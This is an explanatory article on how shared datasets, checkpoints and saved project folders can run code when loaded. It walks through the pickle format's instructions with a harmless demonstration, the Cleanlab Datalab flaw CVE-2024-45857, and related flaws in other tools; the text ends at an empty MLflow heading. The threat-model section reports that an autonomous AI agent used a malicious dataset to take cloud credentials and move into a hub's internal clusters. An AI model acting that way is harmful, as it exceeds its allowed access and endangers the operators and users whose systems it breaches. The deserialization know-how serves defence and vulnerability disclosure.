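# Shared Datasets, Checkpoints and Project Folders That Run Code When Loaded

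## What is shared in machine-learning work, and what loading it means

Machine learning fits a program's behaviour to examples. The work produces many files, such as the examples, the fitted models, half-finished versions of those models, and the results of checks on the data. People often share these files, and some common file types can run a program on the recipient's computer when opened, which few people expect of files they think of as data.

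Suppose two colleagues are preparing a collection of labelled photographs. One of them runs Datalab, a tool in the open-source library Cleanlab that searches a dataset for wrong labels, near-duplicates and other faults. The audit takes an afternoon, so she saves the results as a folder and posts a link in the team chat. Her colleague downloads the folder and, having imported the tool, opens it with one line of Python:

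```python
lab = Datalab.load("photo_audit")
```

A user who loads the folder to get a list of suspicious photographs will get one. The folder holds files in several formats, including a pickle (Python's built-in format for saved objects), which can specify functions for Python to call during loading. If someone has tampered with the pickle, the line of code that loads the folder also runs whatever program they put there, and the user may see nothing different on the screen.

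### Saving and loading

An *artifact*, here, is any file or folder saved from machine-learning work and loaded again later. Examples include datasets, audit results and checkpoints, which are snapshots of the numbers a model has learned (its weights). The photo audit is a *saved project directory*, a folder where a tool stores its working state, usually as several files in different formats. A user reopens it with one load call. The folder form matters for safety because the load function reads the files without the user choosing them, and one bad file is enough to run harmful code.

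While a program runs, its data sits in memory as objects that point to one another. For example, a table points to its columns, and each column points to its values. Disks store and network connections carry only sequences of bytes, so saving or sending these objects requires *serialization*, which converts them to bytes. *Deserialization* rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Loading an artifact nearly always means deserializing it, plus any setup the tool does around that step.

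The danger depends on how much of the rebuilding the file controls. The loader for a CSV file (a table stored as text with commas between the values) follows its own fixed steps to split the text into lines, split each line at the commas and fill in the table. A hostile CSV can contain false numbers, but the format has no way to specify a function for the loader to call. In other formats, the file can specify which types of object Python should build, and sometimes which functions it should call to build them.

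*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-contained formats, which hold everything a single load call needs to restore a model, from formats that hold only the weights or the settings and require the recipient to supply the model's definition separately. Self-contained files are much easier to share. They can restore a model with unusual parts exactly as its maker left it, but only if the format is expressive enough to describe those parts, and a format that expressive can often describe an attack too. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness of the vulnerable formats to this tension between flexibility and security.

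The danger is *arbitrary code execution*, in which a program of the attacker's choosing runs on the victim's machine with the victim's permissions. The *payload* is the part of a malicious artifact that does what the attacker wants. It can be a single instruction that fetches a larger program from the internet, and the rest of the artifact can be genuine. A checkpoint with a payload may classify photographs exactly as well as it did without one.

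A *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. CVE-2025-1550, for example, describes a flaw in the model loader of Keras, a deep-learning library. CVEs describe flaws in software, not malicious files, and a loader that runs code by design may have no entry. A lack of CVEs is also weak evidence that a loader is safe. No CVE covered Keras's current file format until Digregorio and colleagues examined the loader by hand, and their reports then led to several.

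### How artifacts travel, and who checks them

Most public sharing happens through hubs, websites where people publish models and datasets for others to download. The largest model hub is Hugging Face, whose *Hub documentation* describes its repositories as version-controlled folders based on Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. Users rarely look inside these folders. They call `load_dataset(...)` or `AutoModel.from_pretrained(...)` with the repository's name, and the library downloads and loads the files.

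According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file in a repository for malware at each commit (each time someone saves a change). A file with no badge may still be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site also lists the functions and modules a pickle file would import, so that visitors can look them over before downloading. Two outside security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, scan models there as well.

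Digregorio and colleagues reviewed the documentation of five popular hubs and found active scanning only at Hugging Face. Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions and datasets, documents no malware or pickle scanning for the models its users upload. It relies mainly on standard formats and on the isolation of its notebooks, which run on Kaggle's machines. That isolation doesn't protect users who download a model and load it on their own laptops. TensorFlow Hub, which moved into Kaggle in 2023, and Keras Hub document no scanning of their own.

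PyTorch Hub is essentially a function, `torch.hub.load()`, that downloads a repository from GitHub, the main website for hosting code, and runs the repository's model-loading script. The PyTorch team lists models on an official page, but the function accepts any public repository and performs no automated scan or integrity check. Git keeps a history of changes, and signed commits can tie a change to the holder of a particular key, but Git itself doesn't examine what a file would do when loaded.

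Teams also share artifacts privately through shared drives, cloud storage and experiment trackers, which are servers that record each training run and the files it produced. These private routes probably matter more for something like a folder of audit results. They usually restrict who may read and write files, but inspection of the contents is optional where it is available at all. Hugging Face now offers similar storage, called Storage Buckets, which its documentation recommends for checkpoints, logs and intermediate artifacts. Its malware scan covers repositories and starts at each commit, but buckets keep no version history, so the scan may not cover them.

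Email and chat services often scan attachments with antivirus software, though large checkpoints tend to be sent as links instead. Antivirus software is also poorly suited to detecting attacks on machine-learning loaders. Hugging Face uses ClamAV, a general-purpose engine, for its malware scan, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that ClamAV's makers did not design it to catch such attacks. There is little reason to expect a mail service's scanner to do better.

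A notebook, a document that mixes text, code and results, is openly a program. Someone can read its code before running it, but they can't as easily read a checkpoint that the code downloads and loads.

Files get fewer checks when they come from someone the recipient works with. A stranger's model on Hugging Face goes through several scanners, but a colleague's folder on the team drive may not be scanned at all.

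### How much there is

Zhao and colleagues counted the contents of fifteen model hubs on 6 July 2024. The largest, and a few others that show the spread, looked like this:

| Hub | Models | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 752,269 | 174,226 |
| Spark NLP | 41,346 | no figure |
| OpenCSG | 26,187 | 327 |
| Kaggle | 5,932 | 355,251 |
| ModelScope | 5,749 | 2,302 |
| PaddlePaddle | 272 | 10,000 |
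| PyTorch Hub | 52 | no figure |

Hugging Face held about 89% of the models in the full count, but Kaggle had about twice as many datasets as Hugging Face. The figure of 52 for PyTorch Hub is misleading because its load function works on any public GitHub repository, not just those on the official list.

These numbers are old. Hugging Face's own listing, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. The newest exact count is in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), which reports a security researcher's scan of the whole site. The scan found 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, more than four times the July 2024 figure. If the two autumn counts measure the same thing, the site was gaining nearly 2,800 model repositories a day, far too many for people to review by hand. Hugging Face also has more than one million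 public datasets.

These counts don't measure danger directly. Many repositories contain only formats that cannot carry code, and malicious ones are a small minority of those that researchers have examined. The counts also leave out everything private, including an unknown number of checkpoints on shared drives.

### The threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do, what the attacker wants, and what the victim does. Digregorio and colleagues describe the one that fits this subject, in which the attacker's powers are fairly modest. The attacker can create or modify an artifact and get it to the victim, either by publishing it on a hub disguised as something legitimate or by sending it directly through email or cloud storage. The attacker has no access to the victim's machine and can't change the victim's settings or the options the victim passes to the load function.

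The victim completes the attack by making an ordinary load call, the one shown in the tool's own tutorial. Unless the library has added a prompt, the victim does not have to click through a warning or give away a password.

From then on, the payload can generally do whatever the victim's account can do. It can read the victim's documents and source code. It may be able to collect passwords saved in the browser, and the keys that many people who train models keep in a settings file so that their scripts can rent computers or reach company storage. Those keys are often worth more than the laptop. In July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, harvested cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters. No one had opened the dataset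 on a desktop. Any service that automatically loads other people's artifacts is a possible victim, and such services tend to hold powerful keys.

Delivery may be easier for the attacker than it sounds. Zhao and colleagues assume that users generally trust well-known hubs and popular contributors, and often put convenience ahead of security checks. They describe two ways to exploit this trust. An attacker can publish from a reputable account using a leaked access token, which may have been stolen from an earlier victim. An attacker can also register a model or dataset name that a respected organisation has abandoned, so that people who still rely on the old name receive the new contents.

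Some evidence supports the assumption about trust. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 53 who had loaded or shared models, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. The sample is small and came through social media and direct invitations, so the exact share means little. The preference is reasonable, since a scanned file is better than an unscanned one, other things being equal, but it becomes a problem if the scan leads people to stop thinking about what the load call does.

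In the photo audit, the folder could contain harmful code even if the colleague who sent it is not malicious. She may have passed on something she received from somebody else. Someone may have taken over her account, or anyone with write access to the drive may have replaced a file after she saved it. Knowing who sent the folder is therefore less important than knowing who could have changed the files.

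### Data poisoning and malicious packages

Two better-known problems look similar and need different defences.

*Data poisoning* means corrupting the examples that a model learns from, so that it learns the wrong thing. An attacker might add several thousand junk messages marked "not junk" to a mail filter's training data, and the filter would then let similar messages through. The harm appears in the model's behaviour after training, and the computer that did the training is unharmed. A malicious artifact, as the term is used here, does its harm when it is loaded, before any training begins, so deleting the data afterwards does not prevent the harm.

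Zhao and colleagues use the potentially confusing term "malicious code poisoning" for code that runs on the machine, not for corrupted examples. One dataset could carry both, but the remedies hardly overlap. Datalab might well detect a batch of wrong labels, since that is its purpose. It can't protect anyone from a payload in the file that holds those labels, because it examines the data only after something has loaded it. A format that can express only numbers and text stops the payload but doesn't keep out any of the poisoned examples.

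*Malicious packages* are a closer parallel. A package is a bundle of code that programmers install to add functions to their own programs, and attackers have long published harmful ones under plausible names. Zhao and colleagues note that attacks on model hubs resemble these attacks on the open-source software supply chain. In both, the victim downloads something from a public site and the attacker's code runs.

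Installing a package and loading a checkpoint differ mostly in what people believe they are doing. People know that a package is a program, so many companies restrict what their staff may install, keep lists of approved versions and watch for reports of bad ones. A checkpoint or a folder of audit results is usually treated as data, so those rules don't cover it. A payload in a pickle doesn't need a suspicious package either, because it can call functions in Python's standard library that start other programs. A malicious checkpoint could therefore steal a team's cloud keys even if the team reviews every package it installs.

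## Why loading a pickle file can run a program

A pickle can call functions because it is a small program. Unlike a CSV file, it contains a sequence of instructions, and the loader carries them out one by one until it reaches an instruction to stop.

### The pickle machine

Python's developers call the part of the loader that carries out these instructions the "pickle machine". They describe it in detailed notes in Python's source code, and the Android project hosts a copy of that code.

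The machine works on a *stack*, a pile of objects that instructions add to or remove from at the top. A second storage area, the *memo*, holds objects that the pickle uses more than once. To rebuild the list `[1, 2]`, a pickle can put an empty list on the stack, put the number 1 above it, append that number to the list, and then do the same with 2. The last instruction, STOP, removes the top object from the stack and returns it as the result of the load.

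Most instructions are this simple. The machine can't do arithmetic, compare two values or repeat a step, and a pickle that used only the instructions for numbers, text and lists would be about as dangerous as a CSV file. The danger comes from a few instructions that give the file access to the rest of Python, three of which matter most.

GLOBAL imports an object by name. Two names follow it in the file, a module and an object in that module, such as `datetime` and `date`. The machine passes them to a method called `find_class`, which imports the module if Python hasn't already done so and returns the object. The machine then puts the object on the stack. `find_class` can return functions as well as classes, and by default it accepts any name in any module on the recipient's computer.

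REDUCE takes a function and a group of arguments from the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the return value in their place.

BUILD sets an object's state. If the object has a method called `__setstate__`, the machine calls that method with the saved state. Otherwise it copies the saved values into the object's attributes.

All three have variants. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a scanner for pickle files, lists five instructions that import by name or code number, and several more that create objects or change existing ones.

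### Why honest objects need these instructions

Pickle saves functions and classes by name. If an audit tool saves an object of a class called `Report`, the pickle contains the name of the class, the name of its module and the values in that report, but none of the class's code. The Python documentation's *pickle* page explains that this is deliberate, because programmers can then fix a bug in the class and still load objects they saved before the fix. But the loader has to import the module to find the class.

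Function calls are just as ordinary. Python's notes show the instructions for rebuilding a small example object that holds the number 42. The pickle imports a helper function and the object's class, then uses REDUCE to call the helper, which makes an empty object. It then creates a dictionary in which `value` is 42 and attaches it to the object with BUILD. In the two oldest versions of the format, even loading the three raw bytes `abc` requires a call to an encoding function. Newer versions have dedicated instructions for bytes and simple objects, but loading dates, NumPy arrays and many other types still involves a call.

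Some objects also need to run code when they are loaded. The documentation's example is an object that reads a text file line by line. Python can't save an open file, so the class saves only the file's name and the current line number. When someone loads the object, its `__setstate__` method reopens the text file and reads forward to the right line. Loading even this non-malicious object runs code that opens a file on the recipient's disk.

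So whether a pickle is safe depends on which function it calls and with what arguments, not just on whether it contains an import or a call.

### How `__reduce__` chooses the call

A programmer can control how Python saves a class's objects by writing a `__reduce__` method, which Python runs when someone saves an object. The method usually returns a tuple (a fixed group of values) of two to six items. The first item is a function or class for Python to call, the second is the arguments for that call, and both are required. The optional items include the object's state, which BUILD will restore, and the contents of list-like or dictionary-like objects. Python writes the name of the function or class and the arguments into the pickle, followed by REDUCE.

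*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of pickle on Hugging Face that also offers a safer loader, illustrates the legitimate use of `__reduce__` with an invented machine-learning library. The library's `Tensor` class has a `__reduce__` method that returns a function, `read_weights_to_tensor`, and a file name. On loading, Python calls the function with the file name, and the function reads the weights and returns the restored tensor (an array of numbers).

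Python doesn't check that the function has anything to do with the object. An attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` returns any function that the victim's copy of Python can import. `__reduce__` runs only when the attacker saves the file. The file contains only the function's name and its arguments, so the victim doesn't need the attacker's class.

An attacker can also write the bytes by hand, without defining a class. The Python documentation gives a one-line example that imports `os.system`, a standard function that runs operating-system commands, and uses it to print "hello world".

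### A harmless example, step by step

The class below uses the same mechanism, but the function it returns is Python's ordinary `print`.

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello from the file",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())      # save

print("before loading")
result = pickle.loads(data)          # load
print("after loading:", result)
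```

The functions `dumps` and `loads` work on bytes in memory, but saving to a file and loading it again would do the same. The program prints three lines:

```
before loading
hello from the file
after loading: None
```

The second message appears because `loads` carried out the instructions in `data`, even though no line of the program prints it directly. The loaded object is `None`, Python's value for "nothing", rather than a `Greeting`, because `print` returns `None`.

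Written by hand in the oldest version of the format, the same instructions fit in 43 bytes:

```python
b"cbuiltins\nprint\n(S'hello from the file'\ntR."
```

The letter `c` stands for GLOBAL, `R` for REDUCE and `.` for STOP. The characters `(`, `S` and `t` build the arguments. The stack changes as follows, with the top on the right.

| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards | Effect outside the machine |
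|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL | the function `print` | none visible |
| 2 | MARK | `print`, a marker | none |
| 3 | STRING | `print`, a marker, the text | none |
| 4 | TUPLE | `print`, a tuple holding the text | none |
| 5 | REDUCE | `None` | **the line appears on the screen** |
| 6 | STOP | empty | `loads` returns `None` |

The call happens at step 5. In the copy of Python's loader that the Chromium project hosts, the code for this step takes the arguments off the stack, finds the function beneath them and then runs one line:

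```python
stack[-1] = func(*args)
```

This line calls whatever function is on the stack with whatever arguments came with it, without checking either. Python normally uses a faster C version of the loader, which follows the same steps.

The loader's main loop reads and carries out one instruction at a time. Only STOP ends the loop normally and returns an object. Until then, the program that called `loads` is waiting and has nothing to inspect.

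A failed load can therefore do harm too. If someone removes the final full stop from the example, `loads` prints the greeting and then raises an error because it finds no further instruction. Every instruction before the damage has already run, though a user who sees an error about a damaged file may reasonably assume that nothing happened.

### Why checking the loaded object is too late

Programmers often check that a value is of the type they expect before using it. A careful version of the photo audit might load a pickle and then refuse to continue unless the result is a dictionary:

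```python
result = pickle.loads(data)
if not isinstance(result, dict):
    raise TypeError("expected a dictionary")
```

When `data` is the greeting pickle, this code raises the error only after the greeting has appeared. If the pickle had instead called a function that copies cloud keys to another computer, the keys would have been copied before the check began. Catching errors during the load doesn't help either.

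A real attack might even pass the check. The format has an instruction that discards the object at the top of the stack, so a pickle can make a call, discard the result and then build a genuine dictionary with the right contents. Tests of a model's accuracy have the same weakness, since someone has to load the model to run them.

A useful check has to examine the bytes before loading, which scanners try to do, or control what `find_class` may return during loading, which is the aim of restricted loaders. The command `python -m pickle` displays the contents of a pickle file by loading it, so even inspecting a file this way can run code. For files from an untrusted source, the Python documentation recommends `python -m pickletools` instead, which lists the instructions without running them.

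### Formats that contain pickle

Many machine-learning files contain a pickle even though their names don't show it. Other libraries' load functions run the pickle machine on these files without the user calling it directly.

| Format | Common file endings | Where the pickle is |
|---|---|---|
| joblib | `.joblib`, `.pkl` | The file is a pickle with a more efficient way of storing large arrays, often in compressed form |
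| dill | `.dill`, `.pkl` | The file is a pickle from a library that can save more kinds of object |
| cloudpickle | `.pkl`, or no fixed ending | The file is a pickle that can also include the code of functions |
| PyTorch checkpoint | `.pt`, `.pth`, `.bin`, `.ckpt` | An archive holds a pickle that describes the model, alongside the raw numbers |
| NumPy object array | `.npy`, `.npz` | A pickle holds the array's contents |
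| NeMo checkpoint | `.nemo` | An archive holds a pickle-based checkpoint |

Joblib is a common way to save models made with scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning. Plain pickle saves functions only by name, which fails for a function defined in a notebook because no module on the recipient's machine contains it. Dill and cloudpickle were made to solve this problem and can store the function's code in the file. Ordinary `pickle.load` can usually open the result if the recipient has the same library installed. Because a cloudpickle file may contain code for legitimate reasons, malicious files are harder to identify.

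A file's ending doesn't always show whether it contains a pickle. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, uses `.npy` both for arrays of numbers, which are plain data, and for arrays of arbitrary Python objects, which contain a pickle. Its load function now won't load object arrays unless the user passes `allow_pickle=True`. PyTorch's load function is now similarly restricted, and permits only a short list of functions by default.

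A PyTorch checkpoint is usually a ZIP file with pickle data inside, and `joblib.load` can open pickle data compressed in several formats. A tool that inspects only the outer file will miss that data.

`Datalab.load`, the call that opened the photo audit, runs this machine too.

### Why pickle persists

Python's documentation for the `pickle` module opens with a warning box: "The pickle module is **not secure**. Only unpickle data you trust." The warning also covers data that someone could have tampered with, so it applies to a colleague's folder on a shared drive as well as to a stranger's upload.

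More than twenty years ago, *3.14.6 Security*, a section of the Python 2.2 manual, already advised against unpickling text of dubious origin. Python then had a safety check that refused to call functions that nobody had marked as safe for unpickling. The developers removed it in Python 2.3. PEP 307, a Python Enhancement Proposal describing changes to the language, explains that nobody had ever done the audit needed to show that the check worked, bugs made it easy to get around, and it gave users "a false sense of security".

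Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), wrote in *new features for 2.3* that unpickling data from an untrusted source "is insane, and nothing can help us there". A comment added to Python's source code the same month describes the change as giving up any pretence that loading untrusted pickles might be safe.

Pickle's developers had decided it was for trusted data only, so they had little reason to restrict it. Machine-learning libraries then adopted it to save models, and people began to exchange those models with strangers.

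People use pickle mainly because it can save almost any Python object with one line of code. JSON, a common text format for structured data, can't do this. When members of a Python mailing list discussed adding a safer alternative to pickle to the standard library, one asked whether JSON was enough. Smith (2013), in *Adding a safe alternative to pickle in the standard library*, replied that JSON had trouble with objects that refer back to themselves and, above all, with arbitrary Python objects. Much of what people save in machine learning doesn't need that flexibility, since a model's weights are only arrays of numbers. But when a programmer wants to save a whole experiment quickly, pickle works on the first try.

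Python's developers add new pickle instructions but never remove old ones or change their meaning, so that old files, such as ten-year-old results, stay readable. The instructions that attackers use will therefore remain too.

Kellas and colleagues also point to habits in machine learning. PyTorch remains the main framework for developing models, its users know pickle, and converting models to other formats can cause problems. When a publisher does convert a model, the old pickle file often stays in the repository. Pickle files can also be added to new language models later. The researchers found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that other people had trained further and published with an extra pickle file, which held only training settings that would fit easily in a text file.

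### How common pickle is

Two studies have counted pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories, and their results look very different.

Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 44.9% contained at least one pickle file, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle. Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered the same kind of content in Safetensors, a format that stores only weights. Many users will have loaded that version, so the 2.1 billion figure overstates how often people load pickles. Repositories with pickle as their only model format had more than 400 million downloads a month, which is a better guide to how many users had no choice.

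Qin and colleagues looked only at repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%. Those 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle files, and their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The studies also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions alone, which they acknowledge are only a proxy for a file's contents. Qin and colleagues started from a longer list of extensions, which gave them 10,125 suspected files. They counted as pickle the 8,859 files that had a valid result from Hugging Face's pickle scan, and tested the other 1,266 themselves. Of those, 685 were pickle, 580 were not, and one was inaccessible.

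This difference in method can't account for most of the gap. The longer list includes every file ending that the earlier study counted as pickle. If Qin and colleagues had counted all 10,125 suspected files without testing them, they would have added 581 files. Even if each of those had been in a repository of its own, the total would have been 1,510 repositories, or about 15%, which is still only a third of the earlier share.

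The age of the repositories is the likelier explanation. The March 2025 sample includes models of any age that were still popular. Many of them date from before Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022, or from when publishers were only starting to adopt it. The later sample excludes all of these by design. Its low share of pickle suggests that people who publish popular models now choose the format much less often, but it doesn't show whether anyone has removed the older files.

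For this reason, the two figures don't show that pickle fell from 45% to 9% of the hub. If every repository in the March 2025 sample kept its files and downloads, adding the newer sample would give about 8,400 repositories with pickle out of 26,700, or 32%. The share would have fallen, but the number of popular repositories with pickle would have risen. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some old repositories will have lost their users or changed their files, and neither sample covers repositories created between April and June 2025. Measuring a fall would require applying the same method to all popular repositories at two dates.

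Both samples also cover only a small part of the hub. The 10,023 newer repositories are about 0.3% of the nearly 3.3 million public model repositories that Düzgün's scan found in November 2026. These studies don't show how common pickle is in the other repositories, in datasets, or in the folders that colleagues send each other. Private folders may well contain more of it, since people have less reason to convert their work to another format when sharing it with a teammate than when publishing a model.

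## Saved folders in data tools: the Cleanlab Datalab case

Datalab saves a pickle because an audit produces more than a list of faults. The tool uses a dataset and, usually, output from a model the user has already trained, such as the probabilities it assigned to each label or its embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each photograph).

Cleanlab's reference page *datalab* describes three sets of results. A table called `issues` has a row for each example, with a quality score between 0 and 1 for every type of fault. A shorter table, `issue_summary`, counts the examples that have each fault. The third, `info`, consists of nested dictionaries with statistics such as each example's nearest neighbours.

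### What the folder contains

The call `lab.save("photo_audit")` writes the Datalab object to a pickle file, `datalab.pkl`, and saves the issue tables beside it as CSV files. CSV suits the tables, but the object also holds `info`, the class names, the task type, the tool's settings and the Cleanlab version that created it. Pickle saves all of this in one call, so the developers didn't have to design a file format.

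According to the reference page, users should save the dataset separately. The photo audit therefore doesn't include the photographs, and its recipient must already have them or get them another way. A recipient who only wants the list of suspicious photographs can read the issues CSV with pandas, a Python library for tables, without loading `datalab.pkl`.

### What happens during the load

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems, printed the loading code in its advisory, HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization in Datalab leads to arbitrary code execution* (2024). In outline, with descriptive names in place of the real ones, the code does this:

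```python
def load_folder(path, data=None):
    stop_if_nothing_exists_at(path)
    lab = pickle.load(datalab_pkl)        # a payload runs here
    check_cleanlab_version(lab)
    fill_in_missing_tables_from_csv(lab, path)
    if data is not None:
        stop_if_dataset_does_not_match(lab, data)
    return lab
```

The first check only establishes that the path exists. It doesn't examine the files, so a folder with one hostile file in it passes.

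The code then opens `datalab.pkl` and calls `pickle.load`. In the real code, a type annotation labels the result as a `Datalab` object, but this gives no protection because Python doesn't enforce such annotations when a program runs. Even if it did, `pickle.load` would have carried out the file's instructions before there was a result to check.

The version check comes next. Datalab stores the version number inside the pickle, so the code can't read it without loading the pickle first.

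The code then reads a table from its CSV file only if the loaded object lacks that table and the file exists. Loading can therefore succeed without the CSV files, but it always requires the pickle.

The last check runs only if the user passes a dataset to `load`. The code computes a hash of this dataset, a short number calculated from its contents, and compares it with the hash of the data recorded in the loaded object. It also compares the number of examples with the number of labels. If the hashes differ, the user sees an error beginning "Data has been modified since Lab was saved."

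This comparison is meant to catch a user who supplies the wrong version of the dataset. It can't rule out tampering with the folder, because the recorded data comes from the pickle itself. If an attacker adds a payload to a genuine audit and leaves the results alone, the comparison will still succeed.

Every check that could reject the folder's contents runs after `pickle.load`. Moving the checks earlier would not solve the problem, because they test whether the folder is compatible with the user's software and data, and a hostile folder can be compatible with both.

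HiddenLayer demonstrated the flaw with a folder whose `datalab.pkl` only printed a word. When a user loads that folder, the word appears, but the load then fails because the pickle returns `None` and the later steps need a Datalab object. If the pickle also contained a real Datalab object, the load would finish normally, with the usual message that Datalab had loaded the folder.

### CVE-2024-45857

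HiddenLayer reported the problem to Cleanlab on 11 July 2024, through the process on Cleanlab's security page. On 6 September it told Cleanlab that it planned to publish on 12 September. It published on that date, 63 days after the first report. HiddenLayer's timeline shows no reply from Cleanlab. The section of Cleanlab's *Security* page for thanking people who report vulnerabilities was still empty in July 2026.

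The official record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2024) republishes, covers Cleanlab 2.4.0 and every later version. The range starts at 2.4.0 because that version's source code already used the same class to load Datalab folders.

The record gives the flaw a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score of 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high severity. Two of the terms behind the score are easy to misread.

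In CVSS, *local* describes how an attack reaches the vulnerable code, not how close the attacker is to the machine. An attack is local if the vulnerable code does not receive the attacker's data directly from a network, which includes cases where someone sends the victim a file and the victim opens it. The attack would therefore be local even if the photo audit came from another continent through a link in the team chat.

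*User interaction required* means that the attack can't succeed until someone other than the attacker does something. An attacker can't use this flaw to break into a laptop just because it has Cleanlab installed. But the required action is a call to `Datalab.load`, the normal way to open an audit.

The formula shows how much these terms matter. For a flaw of this kind, CVSS adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for how much damage it can do, and rounds the total up to one decimal place:

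- Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.83
- Damage: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87
- Total: about 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8

The 0.55 stands for "local" and the 0.62 for "user interaction required". The 0.77 and 0.85 stand, respectively, for a simple attack and one that needs no existing account on the victim's machine. The damage figure is the highest this version of the scoring system allows for a flaw confined to one component, because a payload can read, change and delete whatever the user can.

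If a scorer chose "network" instead of "local", the attack vector value would rise from 0.55 to 0.85 and the total score would be 8.8. If the attack stayed local but needed no user interaction, the user interaction value would rise from 0.62 to 0.85 and the total would be 8.4.

There is little sign that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a demonstration was public but did not mark the flaw as actively exploited. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting cleanlab package* (2024), an entry in a security company's database, lists a forecast 0.05% chance of exploitation. Such forecasts rely heavily on attacks that security systems can observe, so they would probably miss a tampered folder on a company's private drive.

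### Whether newer versions are safe

Cleanlab has released four versions since HiddenLayer's advisory, and vulnerability databases differ on whether the flaw affects them. Snyk's *cleanlab vulnerabilities* flags every release from 2.4.0 onward, including 2.9.0, which came out on 13 January 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1254* (2026), an entry from the Python advisory database, ends the affected range at 2.6.6, as do GitHub's advisory, which appears in GCVE's *GHSA-8CM9-RRGC-4PCJ* (2024), and GitLab's *CVE-2024-45857* (2024).

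| Database | Affected versions | Flags 2.6.6? | Flags 2.9.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official CVE record | 2.4.0 onward | Yes | Yes |
| Snyk | 2.4.0 onward | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub | 2.4.0 to 2.6.6 | Yes | No |
| Python advisory database | 2.4.0 to 2.6.6 | Yes | No |
| GitLab | 2.4.0 to 2.6.6 | Yes | No |

GitHub's advisory may have the shorter range because the reviewer simply recorded the newest version that existed. GitHub reviewed the advisory on 12 September 2024, when 2.6.6 was the newest release, and version 2.7.0 followed two weeks later. The entry gives 2.6.6 as the last affected version and doesn't name a fixed one. The Python advisory database published its entry in July 2026 with the same range and description, which it probably copied from GitHub.

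GitLab's entry also casts doubt on whether 2.7.0 fixed the flaw. It ends the range of affected versions at 2.6.6 but lists no solution as available yet. If 2.7.0 had fixed the flaw, upgrading would be the solution.

Safety, another vulnerability service, marks 2.7.0 as "Not secure". The release notes for that version, which appear in Safety's *Cleanlab*, describe a new check for misleading patterns in image datasets, along with tutorials and faster internal functions. They list no security fix and no change to saving or loading.

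In March 2026, Cleanlab's published source code for Datalab still sent `load` through the function that HiddenLayer had criticised, with no warning to the user. That function is in a separate file, so someone could have fixed it there. But Snyk still reports that no fixed version exists, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-45857* (2024) lists neither a solution nor a workaround from Cleanlab, so the safest reading is that 2.9.0 remains vulnerable.

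It was also still the latest version on 18 November 2026, according to Cleanlab's page on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Handshake Acquires Cleanlab To Build Data Quality And Evaluation Capabilities* that Handshake bought Cleanlab in January 2026 and planned to have Cleanlab's team lead its AI research. That may leave less time for the open-source library, though Chowdhry doesn't discuss the library's maintenance.

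The disagreement matters because many teams use dependency checkers, programs that compare the packages a project uses with a vulnerability database. Suppose a team has Cleanlab 2.6.6 and its checker uses the Python advisory database. The checker raises an alert, the team upgrades to 2.9.0, and the alert disappears. The team will reasonably think it has fixed the problem, but `Datalab.load` probably still runs any code in the pickle.

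A checker that uses Snyk's data will keep raising the alert. This is more accurate, but with no safe version to install, the team may eventually mute the warning. Teams that use Cleanlab but never load a saved folder also get the alert. Dependency checkers cannot detect whether a particular folder is malicious, because they examine only the installed packages.

### The same design in other tools

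Cleanlab's sister library CleanVision, which looks for image faults such as blur or extreme darkness, saves its results in almost the same way. Its source code writes two tables, `issues.csv` and `issue_summary.csv`, then removes those tables from a copy of the audit object and pickles the rest as `imagelab.pkl`.

The loading code follows the familiar order of checking that the folder exists, loading the pickle, comparing version numbers and reading the tables. If the versions differ, it only warns that "Things may be broken!" and continues loading. CVE-2024-45857 doesn't cover CleanVision, which is a separate package, so a dependency checker won't flag it based on that entry.

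#### ydata-profiling

The library ydata-profiling produces a report on a table's columns, such as their typical values and how much data is missing. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Load in Serialized Profile Load* (2024) describes the flaw in version 3.7.0 and later. A saved report is a pickle that contains a hash of the table, the settings, the computed statistics and the report itself. The load function can reject a report whose settings don't match the user's, but only after it has loaded the pickle.

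Sharing is part of the purpose here. HiddenLayer notes that the save and load functions let people share reports with each other.

The maintainers' response resembles Cleanlab's. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-37062* (2024), last modified in June 2026, lists no solution or workaround from them. *CVE-2024-37062* by Miggo, another security company, ends the affected range at 4.8.3 but names no patched version. A dependency checker using that range would treat later versions as safe even though no fix is named, as happens with Cleanlab.

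#### MLflow

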